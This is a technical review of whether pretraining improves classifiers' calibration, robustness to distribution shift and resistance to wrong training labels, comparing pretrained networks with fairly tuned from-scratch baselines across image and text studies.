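Kaiming He and colleagues closed the accuracy gap in object detection by training the randomly initialised network for longer. A year later Hendrycks and colleagues found gaps in calibration and OOD detection, but they tried longer training only on data with wrong labels. For their uncertainty results, they used a single baseline recipe of 100 passes over the data. A longer or better-tuned run might have narrowed or widened those gaps.

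### What a fair baseline needs

Both networks should get the same labelled examples from the task, including any held-out examples used to choose settings or fit a temperature. The pretrained network has also learned from other data. That is acceptable when the question is whether to download ImageNet weights, but finding out why the weights help also requires a network pretrained on the task's own data.

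The baseline trained from scratch should be allowed as much total computation as the pretrained model, including pretraining. A long run on a small dataset can overfit, so the experimenter can save the baseline at intervals and keep the version that does best on held-out data, even if that version used less computation.

Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch also need different training schedules. Mathis, Yüksekgönül and colleagues (2019), in *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*, trained networks to locate points on horses' bodies. In a later version of the study, they searched for the best settings for each type of network separately. A ResNet-50 worked best with an initial learning rate of 0.0001 when pretrained and 0.0005 when trained from scratch. Restarts, which raise the learning rate back up several times during training, helped networks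 trained from scratch but made pretrained ones worse.

Regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting, needs the same care. Guo and colleagues increased the weight decay of a 110-layer network and found that calibration kept improving well past the value that gave the best accuracy. A baseline tuned for accuracy may therefore be poorly tuned for calibration.

Final accuracy is the hardest thing to hold equal. An experimenter could try to match it by giving the baseline more task data or stopping the pretrained network early, but either step makes the comparison unequal in another way. It is usually more practical to report both accuracies and adjust for the difference.

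### How the 2019 recipes compare

In the CIFAR uncertainty experiments, the two networks shared their design and their task data but little else:

| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Task training images | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Other training images | none | 1.28 million |
| Passes over the task data | 100 | 10 |
| Images processed in total, with repeats | 5 million | 128.6 million |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
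| Dropout | 30% | none |
| Accuracy on clean test images | not reported | not reported |

All the images measured 32 by 32 pixels, so image counts are comparable. Pretraining took 100 passes over the shrunken ImageNet, and the pretrained network processed about 26 times as many images as the baseline. The baseline would have needed roughly 2,570 passes over CIFAR to match that.

Dropout probably doesn't explain the baseline's worse calibration, because dropout discourages overfitting and only the baseline used it. The learning rate and the number of passes are more likely causes. Their product, a crude measure of how far training on the task can move the weights, is a thousand times larger for the baseline. This left much less room for the pretrained network to become overconfident about the CIFAR training images.

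The missing accuracies remain a separate doubt, because the study's supplement doesn't give them either.

The missing temperature-scaled baseline also seems to matter. Guo and colleagues trained Wide Residual Networks from scratch and measured an ECE of 4.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.0% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.5% and 2.3%. The pretrained networks in the 2019 study, without temperature scaling, had errors of 1.2% and 2.5% on the equivalent measure. The two studies used different networks and grouped their predictions differently, so small differences between these figures mean little. Still, temperature scaling seems to calibrate a network trained from scratch about as well as pretraining did.

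### Why more training can make confidence worse

Training usually reduces the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss can keep falling after the network has classified every training example correctly, because the network can become more confident by increasing the differences between its scores, without changing any answers.

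With two classes, suppose that the top class leads the other by $m$ in raw score. The loss on one example is then

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m}) \text{ if the answer is right,} \qquad \ln(1 + e^{m}) \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

A larger lead makes the loss on a right answer slightly smaller and the loss on a wrong answer much larger. Take a network that gets all its training examples right and 90% of its test examples, with the same lead on every example:

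| Lead $m$ | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Confidence minus test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 | +0.08 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 | +0.10 |

The training loss keeps falling as the lead grows, but the best lead on the test set is about 2.2, where the network's confidence matches its 90% accuracy. Training past that point worsens calibration without changing test accuracy.

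Guo and colleagues observed much the same thing in a real network, a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both the test error and the test loss immediately dropped. Over the rest of training, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was trading reliable probabilities for accuracy. They also found that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, which fits the same mechanism, though they did not claim that size was the cause.

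Longer training could therefore help a from-scratch network catch up in accuracy while it falls further behind in calibration. The result then depends largely on when training stops. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out error will often give a more overconfident network than choosing the one with the lowest held-out loss.

This makes early stopping a rival explanation for the 2019 calibration gain. Fine-tuning lasted only 10 passes on CIFAR, with very small steps, and may have ended before confidence exceeded accuracy. If so, a baseline stopped at its lowest held-out loss should be much better calibrated than the one in the study, and a pretrained network fine-tuned for much longer should become overconfident. Hendrycks and colleagues reported neither test. They also didn't report training accuracies for these networks, which would help show whether fine-tuning had reached the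 stage where confidence grows without a matching gain in accuracy.

Pretrained weights don't guarantee good calibration. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species, and its expected calibration error was 9.2% before temperature scaling and 1.9% after. They didn't compare it with a bird classifier trained from scratch, so pretraining may still have helped.

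Even if early stopping explains the whole gain, pretraining could be partly responsible. A pretrained network may reach good accuracy in ten passes over the training data, whereas a randomly initialised one stopped that early will usually be much less accurate. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, stopping before the test loss got worse would have lowered accuracy by about two points. Temperature scaling improves calibration without reducing accuracy.

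### Familiar and unfamiliar horses

Mathis and colleagues tested longer training from scratch together with a shift in the data. They labelled 22 body parts, such as the nose, knees and hip, in 8,114 video frames of 30 Thoroughbred horses. They trained networks on frames from ten randomly chosen horses, then tested them on other frames of those ten and on frames of the remaining twenty. They repeated the experiment with three different choices of training horses. The new horses differed in coat colour, and their videos differed in light and background.

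Error was the distance between the predicted point and the labelled one, divided by the distance from the horse's eye to its nose. After 100,000 training steps, the networks trained from scratch did worse than the pretrained ones on the familiar horses and had about twice the error on the new ones. With most of the frames available for training, the error on new horses was up to three times as large.

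The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 600,000 steps, following He and colleagues' example of a sixfold schedule, and compared it with a pretrained one trained for 100,000:

| Frames used for training | Familiar horses | New horses |
|---|---|---|
| About 160 (5%) | did not catch up | did not catch up |
| About 1,470 (50%) | nearly caught up | did not catch up |

The results on familiar horses agree with the 2018 findings, but those on new horses do not. The long run made about 400 passes over the 1,470 frames. Its error on familiar horses nearly matched the pretrained network's, but its error on new horses stopped improving early and stayed well above that of the pretrained network.

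Total computation was still unequal, since the long run processed 600,000 images and a typical ImageNet pretraining run processes over a hundred million. But the error on new horses had levelled off long before the end of the long run, so many more passes over the same ten horses would probably not have helped. Poor tuning is also unlikely to explain the gap. In the later version, Mathis and colleagues chose the learning-rate schedules by how well they worked on the new horses, and training from scratch still didn't catch up with pretraining on those horses.

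A further experiment suggests that part of the difference came from normalisation. For each horse, the researchers replaced the averages and spreads stored in the network's batch normalisation layers with values computed from that horse's own frames, which requires no labels. This reduced the error from 0.40 to 0.27 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and from 0.19 to 0.17 for a pretrained one, so the gap between them fell by about half. These figures appear to average the familiar and the new horses. The gap also shrank for the four other network designs, by between a sixth and three quarters, but never disappeared.

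Pretraining did not eliminate the extra error on new horses either. Without the normalisation adjustment, a pretrained ResNet-50 had an error of 0.115 on familiar horses and 0.271 on new ones.

This study tests position prediction rather than classification. Its networks don't output class probabilities, and it measures how far off the predicted positions are, so it provides no evidence about calibration. It does show that a network trained from scratch can match a pretrained one on an ordinary test set of familiar data and still do much worse after a shift.

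### Pretraining on the task's own data

ImageNet pretraining adds extra images and splits training into two stages, often with a different objective in each. Researchers can separate these effects by pretraining on the task's own training set. If that works as well as pretraining on ImageNet, the extra images were unnecessary.

El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021), in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, tried this with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Their method, SplitMask, divides each image's patches into two halves and trains the network to use one half to predict a simplified code for each patch in the other. It also trains the network to give the two halves similar overall descriptions. The network first trains this way without labels, then trains on the same images with their labels.

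These are the accuracies, in percent, for the larger of their two networks:

| Task | Training images | Random start | Pretrained on ImageNet labels | Pretrained on the task's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species (iNaturalist 2018) | 437,513 | 59.6 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| Species (iNaturalist 2019) | 265,240 | 68.1 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Food | 75,750 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| Paintings | 52,867 | 37.6 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
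| Sketches | 49,115 | 34.9 | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| Clip art | 34,019 | 41.9 | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| Car models | 8,144 | 36.9 | 92.1 | 93.1 |

Accuracy on car models rose from 36.9% to 93.1% with no additional images. ImageNet labels were slightly better for food, paintings, sketches and clip art, but these differences were tiny compared with the gains over starting from random weights.

Much of those gains may reflect a weak baseline, though. Pretraining on the smaller datasets lasted up to 5,000 passes, which added a great deal of computation. El-Nouby and colleagues did include a longer baseline in their object detection experiments on COCO. Doubling its training from 36 to 72 passes raised the smaller network's average precision from 38.3 to 42.8, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to the 45.3 reached with pretraining on COCO images. For the larger network, doubling the training raised average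 precision from 40.7 to 43.0, closing a little over a third of the gap to the 46.8 reached with pretraining. Here too, pretraining used far more computation, about 3,000 passes over COCO.

The pretraining method also mattered. DINO, which trains a network to produce matching outputs for differently altered views of the same picture, reached only 43.1 with the larger network when pretrained on COCO. This was about the same as longer training from scratch, so two stages of training are not enough by themselves. El-Nouby and colleagues suspect that DINO does worse on COCO because it was designed for ImageNet pictures, which usually show one central object, while COCO pictures show several.

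In *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2021) trained a detector on small versions of the COCO images and then on full-sized ones, using the ordinary detection labels and the same objective throughout. After 36 passes on small images and 12 on full-sized ones, the detector scored 41.5. Training from scratch on full-sized images for 72 passes gave 41.1 with group normalisation and 39.6 with synchronised batch normalisation. The two-stage run was also faster, taking 1.5 days on an eight-processor machine against 2.4 and 3.8 days. The two-stage detector beat the better baseline by 0.4 points, less than the 1.5-point difference between the two normalisation methods.

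The results for text are similar. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, used ELECTRA, a language network that learns by spotting which words in a passage a second network has filled in wrongly. They pretrained a small version on the text of each of ten tasks and compared it with the standard version, pretrained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Pretraining on the task's own text won on seven of the ten. Here are six of them, with accuracies in percent:

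| Task | Size of the task's text | Random start | Pretrained on the task's text | Pretrained on Wikipedia and books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 27 MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 43 MB | 82.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 65 MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 139 MB | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Linking words (Discovery) | 293 MB | 17.0 | 22.4 | 24.6 |
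| Product reviews (Amazon) | 1,427 MB | 93.9 | 96.3 | 96.1 |

Outside text clearly helped with MNLI and the linking words. To check whether the amount of text or its subject mattered more, Krishna and colleagues pretrained on pieces of Wikipedia as large as each task's own text. On MNLI this gave 78.6%, almost the same as pretraining on the task's own text, so the standard version's advantage there seems to come from having much more text.

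Several of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers split the QQP data randomly into two halves and pretrained one network on each. After fine-tuning, networks pretrained on one half scored about 84.5% and those pretrained on the other about 88.5%, whichever half they were fine-tuned on. Given this four-point gap between random halves of the same dataset, a 0.4-point lead for pretraining on the task's own text is weak evidence that it helps.

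On the paraphrase task, PAWS, the randomly initialised network scored 50.0%, which is what guessing would give with two classes, so it had learned nothing useful. The same happened when Krishna and colleagues trained a larger network, RoBERTa, from scratch on MNLI, which has three classes, and it scored 31.8%. When a baseline does this badly, the training itself has probably failed, and a different learning rate or a longer run might fix it. Pretraining solved the problem in both cases, but the size of the improvement reflects the difficulty of training these networks more than the value of the pretraining text.

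The main results of these studies concern accuracy, so they don't settle where the 2019 gains in uncertainty estimation came from. A direct test would add a third network to the 2019 comparison, pretrained on the CIFAR images without their labels. If its calibration and OOD detection matched those of the ImageNet network, the gains would not depend on outside images. Equal accuracy alone would not show this, because networks pretrained on different data can score the same and still fail on different inputs. On QQP, the two kinds of pretrained network had almost the same accuracy, yet on 8.9% of the test questions one was right and the other wrong, compared with about 5% for two networks with the same kind of pretraining.

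## Why does pretraining protect against wrong labels, and does the protection last?

A network trained from scratch on correct labels can catch up with a pretrained one in accuracy if it trains for longer. But when many labels are wrong, Hendrycks and colleagues found on CIFAR that long training eventually lowers accuracy. This happens because the network learns useful patterns first and fits the wrong labels later. Pretraining lets the network learn the useful patterns sooner, but how much this helps depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

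### Shared patterns first, individual errors later

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in response to each example, and examples that look alike and share a label change the weights in nearly the same direction.

Suppose the training set has 100 photographs of cats. Sixty are labelled "cat", and the other 40 are randomly labelled with nine other classes, so each wrong label appears on only four or five photographs. The network first learns what the cats have in common, and at this stage it predicts "cat" even for most of the mislabelled photographs.

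After that, the correctly labelled cats have a low loss and produce only small gradients, so the 40 wrong labels start to dominate the weight updates. A cat labelled "truck" looks like any other cat, so the network can fit its label only by using details of that picture, such as a mark in the background. This memorisation makes the network worse on new images, so test accuracy peaks and then falls unless early stopping ends training near the peak.

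This assumes that the wrong labels follow no pattern. If annotators labelled every cat seen from the side as "dog", the mistakes would follow a pattern, as the correct labels do, and the network could learn them just as early.

### What the theory proves

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a version of this account for a simple network. It assumes that the inputs form tight clusters, each belonging to one class. The network has one hidden layer and random starting weights, and gradient descent trains only the weights leading into that layer. Each class is labelled with a number between −1 and 1, and the predicted class is the one whose number is closest to the network's output.

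If the clusters are tight enough and the hidden layer is large enough, the network soon assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. The theorem holds when the share of wrong labels in each cluster is at most $\delta/8$, where $\delta$ is the smallest gap between two class numbers. A wrong label is off by at most 2, so the wrong labels move the cluster's average label by at most $\delta/4$. Another class becomes the closest only if the average moves by at least $\delta/2$.

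With two classes at −1 and 1, the gap is 2 and the theorem tolerates 25% wrong labels. With ten classes, the gap is at most 2/9 and the tolerance drops below 3%. Real networks can tolerate far more wrong labels than this. When Li and colleagues scrambled half the labels in a set of handwritten digits and stopped training early, a four-layer network still gave the true class for nearly all the training images. The theorem explains why early stopping helps, but it doesn't reliably predict how much it helps.

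The proof separates the network's error into components. As long as the weights have moved only a little, each component shrinks by a nearly constant factor per step:

$$r_i(\tau) \approx (1 - \eta s_i^2)^{\tau}\, r_i(0)$$

Here $r_i(\tau)$ is component $i$ of the error after $\tau$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and $s_i$ measures how strongly the weights affect that component. $s_i$ is large for patterns shared by a whole cluster and small for differences between examples within a cluster. Suppose $\eta s_i^2$ is 0.5 for a shared pattern and 0.001 for an individual label. Ten steps then remove 99.9% of the shared error but only 1% of the individual error. After 5,000 steps, over 99% of the individual error is also gone, so the network has memorised the wrong label.

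Li and colleagues also proved that memorising wrong labels requires moving the weights far from their starting values. If two inputs are at most $\varepsilon_0$ apart and their labels differ by $\delta$, fitting both labels requires the weights to move a distance roughly proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon_0$, so they must move further when the inputs are more alike. A penalty on distance from the starting weights could therefore limit memorisation, as early stopping does.

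### What a pretrained start changes

The theorem requires random starting weights, so it doesn't cover full fine-tuning. It could cover a new, randomly initialised network trained on top of frozen pretrained layers, provided that those layers place images of the same class close together.

The same reasoning suggests that pretraining helps in two ways. A pretrained network already has useful features, so it needs fewer steps to learn the shared pattern and can reach good accuracy before it has memorised many of the wrong labels. And since a good solution lies near the pretrained weights, engineers can fine-tune with small steps and few passes through the data, which gives the network less opportunity to memorise those labels. The CIFAR networks that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes probably benefited in both ways.

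These features need not come from other images. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels, using SimCLR. They then trained it for ten passes with partly wrong labels, and compared it with networks that started from random or ImageNet weights. These are the accuracies on correctly labelled test images, in percent:

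| Wrong training labels | Random start | ImageNet start | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

Szczecina and colleagues conclude that starting from ImageNet weights offers little advantage over starting from random ones as label noise increases. Their results support this only at 80% noise, where runs with ImageNet weights also varied widely. At 60% noise, ImageNet weights added 14.5 points.

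Ten passes is a short run for the randomly initialised network, which reached only 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, a low figure for that dataset. The researchers repeated one comparison, CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, for 100 passes. The network trained from scratch took longer to reach its peak accuracy and then got worse quickly, while the pretrained one peaked higher and declined more slowly. In this case, the longer run did not remove the advantage of pretraining.

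A test on satellite photographs fits the idea that staying near the starting weights helps. Szczecina and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision network pretrained by self-supervision on a large image collection. With 40% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of full fine-tuning fell from 96.8% to 92.9%. The accuracy of linear probing, which can't change the pretrained layers, fell about half as much, from 94.4% to 92.6%. Linear probing still ended slightly less accurate because it had started lower.

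### Random errors and web errors

Most of these experiments use random label errors because they are easy to create. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, compared random errors with mistakes from image search. They searched Google for the class names and for images similar to the training images, and had three to five people check whether each result showed the class. They replaced between 0% and 80% of the correct training images with wrong search results, and also made training sets with the same shares of randomly changed labels.

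One of their two tasks was to recognise 196 car models from 8,144 training images. They trained a large network, Inception-ResNet-v2, for up to 300 passes from scratch or up to 150 passes from ImageNet weights, with a separate search for training settings for each start. This is a much stronger baseline than a ten-pass run. The table shows the highest accuracy each network reached at any point in training, in percent:

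| Wrong labels | Random errors, pretrained | Random errors, from scratch | Web errors, pretrained | Web errors, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| 20% | 81.3 | 69.9 | 86.9 | 84.9 |
| 40% | 69.3 | 40.4 | 82.2 | 77.4 |
| 60% | 47.5 | 9.1 | 73.2 | 66.2 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 3.1 | 60.0 | 43.3 |

The pretrained network and the one trained from scratch were almost equally accurate when the labels were correct, but the pretrained network was 29 points ahead when 40% of the labels were randomly wrong. A general advantage in accuracy can't explain that gap, so pretraining protected against the random errors.

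Web errors did less damage than random errors, and pretraining helped less against them. With 40% web errors, the pretrained network led the one trained from scratch by only about five points. That lead disappeared when Jiang and colleagues tuned the amount of dropout and trained for 100 more passes over the data. The network trained from scratch then reached 84.0% accuracy, against 83.4% for the pretrained one. With 40% random errors, the pretrained network still led by 13 points after the same tuning and extra training.

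Jiang and colleagues suggest that label errors from web searches do less harm than random ones because the wrong images resemble the right ones. A search for ladybirds, for example, also returns other insects. Many of the wrong images belong to none of the classes in the task, so they probably interfere less with learning the other classes than randomly relabelled images do.

Their other task used 100 ImageNet classes at reduced resolution. Pretraining gave larger gains there, but the pretrained network had already learned those classes from correct labels. The car results are therefore a better test of whether pretraining protects against wrong labels on a new task.

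### What happens when training continues

The accuracies above come from the best moment in each run, which Jiang and colleagues identified using correctly labelled test images. An engineer who has only noisy labels may stop at a worse moment. For the 100 ImageNet classes, these are the best accuracies and those at the end of training:

| Wrong labels | Pretrained, best → final | From scratch, best → final |
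|---|---|---|
| 40% random | 81.6 → 61.0 | 56.9 → 43.5 |
| 60% random | 80.5 → 40.9 | 44.6 → 26.0 |
| 80% random | 76.1 → 19.7 | 25.9 → 14.0 |
| 40% web | 80.7 → 74.0 | 64.5 → 54.7 |
| 80% web | 76.3 → 64.6 | 48.8 → 39.8 |

The pretrained network memorises random label errors too. At 80% noise, its lead shrinks from 50 points to fewer than six. Pretraining greatly improves the network's peak performance but doesn't prevent the decline that follows.

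The decline is smaller with web errors. When 40% of the labels in a dataset of car models were web errors, the pretrained network finished training only 0.8 points below its best accuracy. Jiang and colleagues infer that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when the errors come from the web, so early stopping helps little.

### BERT's three phases

Some pretrained language networks resist random label errors for longer. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied named entity recognition, in which a network classifies each word of a text as part of the name of a person, organisation, place or other thing, or as not part of a name. They randomly changed up to half the training labels and fine-tuned BERT.

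Training went through three phases. During fitting, BERT's scores on the training and validation data rose quickly. During the settling phase, which lasted several passes through the data, neither score changed much, and BERT gave mislabelled words their correct class. Finally, BERT memorised the wrong labels, and its validation score fell. With 30% wrong labels, the validation score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with correct labels.

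The plateau makes the exact stopping point less important. It also makes wrong labels easy to find, because they still have a high loss. After four passes, Tänzer and colleagues split the training examples into high-loss and low-loss groups. When 30% of the labels were wrong, 98% of the examples in the high-loss group were mislabeled, and that group contained 96% of all the mislabeled examples.

A BERT network with random starting weights scored lower overall and had no settling phase. It fitted the wrong labels steadily from early on. Tänzer and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, though they don't report tuning the training settings separately for the random start. Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a settling phase. An image network pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on CIFAR-10 with BERT's settings, began to memorise wrong labels immediately.

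Resistance to rare patterns is a disadvantage when those patterns are correct. BERT needed about 25 sentences containing a class before it predicted that class at all, and about 100 before its performance levelled off.

### Errors that people make

When people label data, they confuse similar classes, misread difficult examples and misunderstand instructions, so their mistakes aren't random. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) imitated such mistakes with neural networks in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*. They trained 10 to 20 "rater" networks on correctly labelled images, then used them to label other images. Each training image got its label from one randomly chosen rater, so difficult images were more likely to be labelled wrongly.

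Gu and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with randomly initialized ones, using three network designs. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs, the pretrained networks were more accurate and generally lost accuracy more slowly as the raters made more errors. On microscope images of lymph node tissue, pretraining didn't help. The researchers think these images differ too much from ImageNet photographs for the pretrained features to be useful.

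The simulated labels only partly resemble human ones. At the lowest noise level, their distance from real human labels for CIFAR-10 was 0.18 (0 means identical), compared with 0.21 for random errors.

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, collected six sets of labels with real mistakes for the names in the same 5,885 news sentences. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model, on each set. They also created two sets of artificial errors at roughly the same noise levels, one matching how often the real labels confused each pair of classes and the other uniformly random. Training on correct labels gave an F1 score of 94.0. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predicted names that are right with the share of true names found.

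| Source of the labels | Noise | Real errors | Artificial, same confusions | Artificial, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, best answer available | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Matching with databases of names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Hand-written rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
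| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

The network lost 2.6 points on average with random errors but almost 20 with real ones. Artificial errors that copied the real confusions between classes caused most of the same loss, so real errors seem to be harmful in large part because they are consistent.

The network's mistakes on the test set also indicate that it learned to overlook the names that the crowd overlooked. Missed names made up 62% of the errors in the crowd's majority vote. They made up 55% of the network's test errors when it was trained on those labels, compared with 14% when it was trained on correct labels.

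Merdjanovska and colleagues then trained networks for 100 passes over the data. When the label errors were artificial, the networks' predictions at first matched the correct labels more often than the noisy ones, as in BERT's settling phase, and the networks memorised the errors later. With real errors, the predictions matched the noisy labels more often from the start.

One test of pretraining used a smaller network, DistilBERT, and one kind of real error, those in the crowd's best available answers. The pretrained and randomly initialised versions both began fitting the wrong labels early, so pretraining did not create a protected phase for these errors. The comparison used scores on the training sentences, so it doesn't show whether the pretrained version still did better on new text.

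### Do pretrained models still need noise-handling methods?

Methods designed for wrong labels often still help pretrained networks, especially if nobody knows when to stop training. Jiang and colleagues developed MentorMix, which gives less weight to examples with a high loss and trains on blends of two images and their labels. On 100 ImageNet classes with random label errors, it raised the pretrained network's best accuracy during training, averaged over all noise levels, by only 1.9 points (from 82.3% to 84.2%), compared with 12.6 points for the network trained from scratch. But at 60% noise, the pretrained network finished training at 77.9% accuracy with MentorMix and 40.9% without it. On car models, where pretraining helped less, MentorMix also raised the average best accuracy, by 8.2 points for random errors and 4.5 for web errors.

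Methods did less for real errors in text. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested six on XLM-RoBERTa and compared them with ideal remedies that require some correct labels. These are the average F1 scores over the six kinds of real error:

| Treatment | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.4 |
| Stopping at the best moment, chosen with correct test labels | 75.1 |
| Best of the six methods | 76.0 |
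| Further fine-tuning on 100 correctly labelled sentences | 80.8 |
| Training only on the correctly labelled sentences | 84.7 |

Even perfect early stopping gained less than a point, as expected if the network learns the errors from the start. Checking 100 sentences by hand gained more than six points, so it was a better use of effort than any of the tested methods.

Wrong labels still harm newer pretrained networks. The 2025 study *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* compares three pretrained networks on X-rays with up to 40% label noise. It measures AUROC, here the chance that an image with a given finding scores higher than one without it. At 40% noise, the network pretrained on ImageNet kept 93.5% of the AUROC it had with clean labels, DINOv2 kept 90.2% and the newer DINOv3 kept 86.3%. DINOv3 scored highest with clean labels but fell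 behind both older networks at 40% noise.

Image-text networks such as CLIP can avoid wrong task labels by classifying without fine-tuning. Another option is prompt tuning, which leaves the network frozen and trains only a few numbers that replace the words around each class name. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that classifying without fine-tuning gives moderate accuracy, but that noise-resistant prompt tuning does better. Even unreliable labels are therefore useful if the training method can cope with the errors.

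### The answer for each kind of error

To separate protection from a general gain in accuracy, one can compare the benefit of pretraining with correct labels and with about 40% wrong ones. The human errors for CIFAR come from a further test by Szczecina and colleagues, who used labels from real annotators and pretrained on the CIFAR images themselves. All the gains are in percentage points of accuracy over training from scratch:

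| Kind of error | Task | Gain with correct labels | Gain with about 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Car models | +0.7 | +28.9 |
| Random | Car models, tuned dropout | −0.5 | +12.9 |
| Random | CIFAR-10 | +5.4 | +9.8 |
| Web | Car models | +0.2 | +4.8 |
| Web | Car models, tuned dropout | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Human | CIFAR-10 | +5.4 | +6.0 |
| Human | CIFAR-100 | +3.2 | +3.7 |

Pretraining strongly protects against random label errors, even compared with a well-tuned baseline that was trained for a long time. The protection lasts only if training stops early enough or a noise-handling method slows memorisation of the wrong labels.

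**Web errors.** The protection is modest. On car models, a well-regularised network trained from scratch did just as well.

When human annotators made the labeling errors, pretraining raised accuracy on CIFAR, but by about as much as it did with correct labels, and the baseline trained for only ten passes over the data. This is evidence that pretraining produces a better classifier, not that it gives special resistance to human mistakes. On text, pretrained networks learned annotators' errors from the start of training, and correcting even a few labels helped more than stopping training early.

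## Are pretrained classifiers better calibrated on familiar data?

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2019 that pretraining at least halved the calibration error on three datasets of small images. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that extra pretraining images made networks more accurate on ImageNet but did not consistently improve their calibration. The two studies differ in the size of the task's dataset, in the baseline, and in whether every network got temperature scaling, any of which could explain the disagreement.

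### A survey of 180 networks

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, each a single design trained in several sizes or versions. Some families, including AlexNet, BiT, SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL, used convolutions, which are layers that slide small filters across the image. ResNeXt-WSL learned to predict the hashtags of social media pictures. Vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer do not use convolutions. Every network was trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet except CLIP, which classified images without fine-tuning.

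The researchers fitted each network's temperature on 10,000 of ImageNet's validation images and measured calibration on the other 40,000. Before temperature scaling, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017. So newer, more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated, although many researchers had feared they would be.

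ECE before temperature scaling depends heavily on a network's average confidence, which incidental training choices can change. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give the labelled class a probability slightly below 100%. Networks trained with some label smoothing had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but the network trained without it had the lowest afterwards.

Temperature scaling also made the differences between families clearer. At equal accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, and BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. All four families were pretrained, so pretraining alone does not determine calibration. Within most families, larger networks were more accurate but had a slightly higher ECE.

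### More pretraining images

To isolate the effect of pretraining data, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks of the same design pretrained on three datasets. The smallest was ImageNet itself, which was also the task's training set, so those networks saw no outside images. The others were ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and JFT-300, a collection of about 300 million labelled images. These are the ECEs after temperature scaling, in percent:

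| Pretraining images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101, three times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| 12.8 million (ImageNet-21k) | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| 300 million (JFT-300) | 1.85 | 2.36 |

The smaller network's ECE hardly changed, and the larger network's went up and then down. Accuracy did improve with more pretraining data, especially for larger networks.

Temperature scaling had left little calibration error for pretraining to remove. The researchers sorted the 40,000 test predictions into 100 groups of 400. At that size, even a perfectly calibrated group would show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 1.6 points at 80% accuracy, or 0.9 points at 95%, by chance. Much of the ECE in the table may therefore be noise, which could hide a small benefit from the extra images.

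The three versions also differed in how long they were pretrained, so Minderer and colleagues trained more BiT networks, changing either the number of pretraining images or the number of training steps and holding the other fixed. The number of images had little consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one comparison of the larger network, longer pretraining cut the classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

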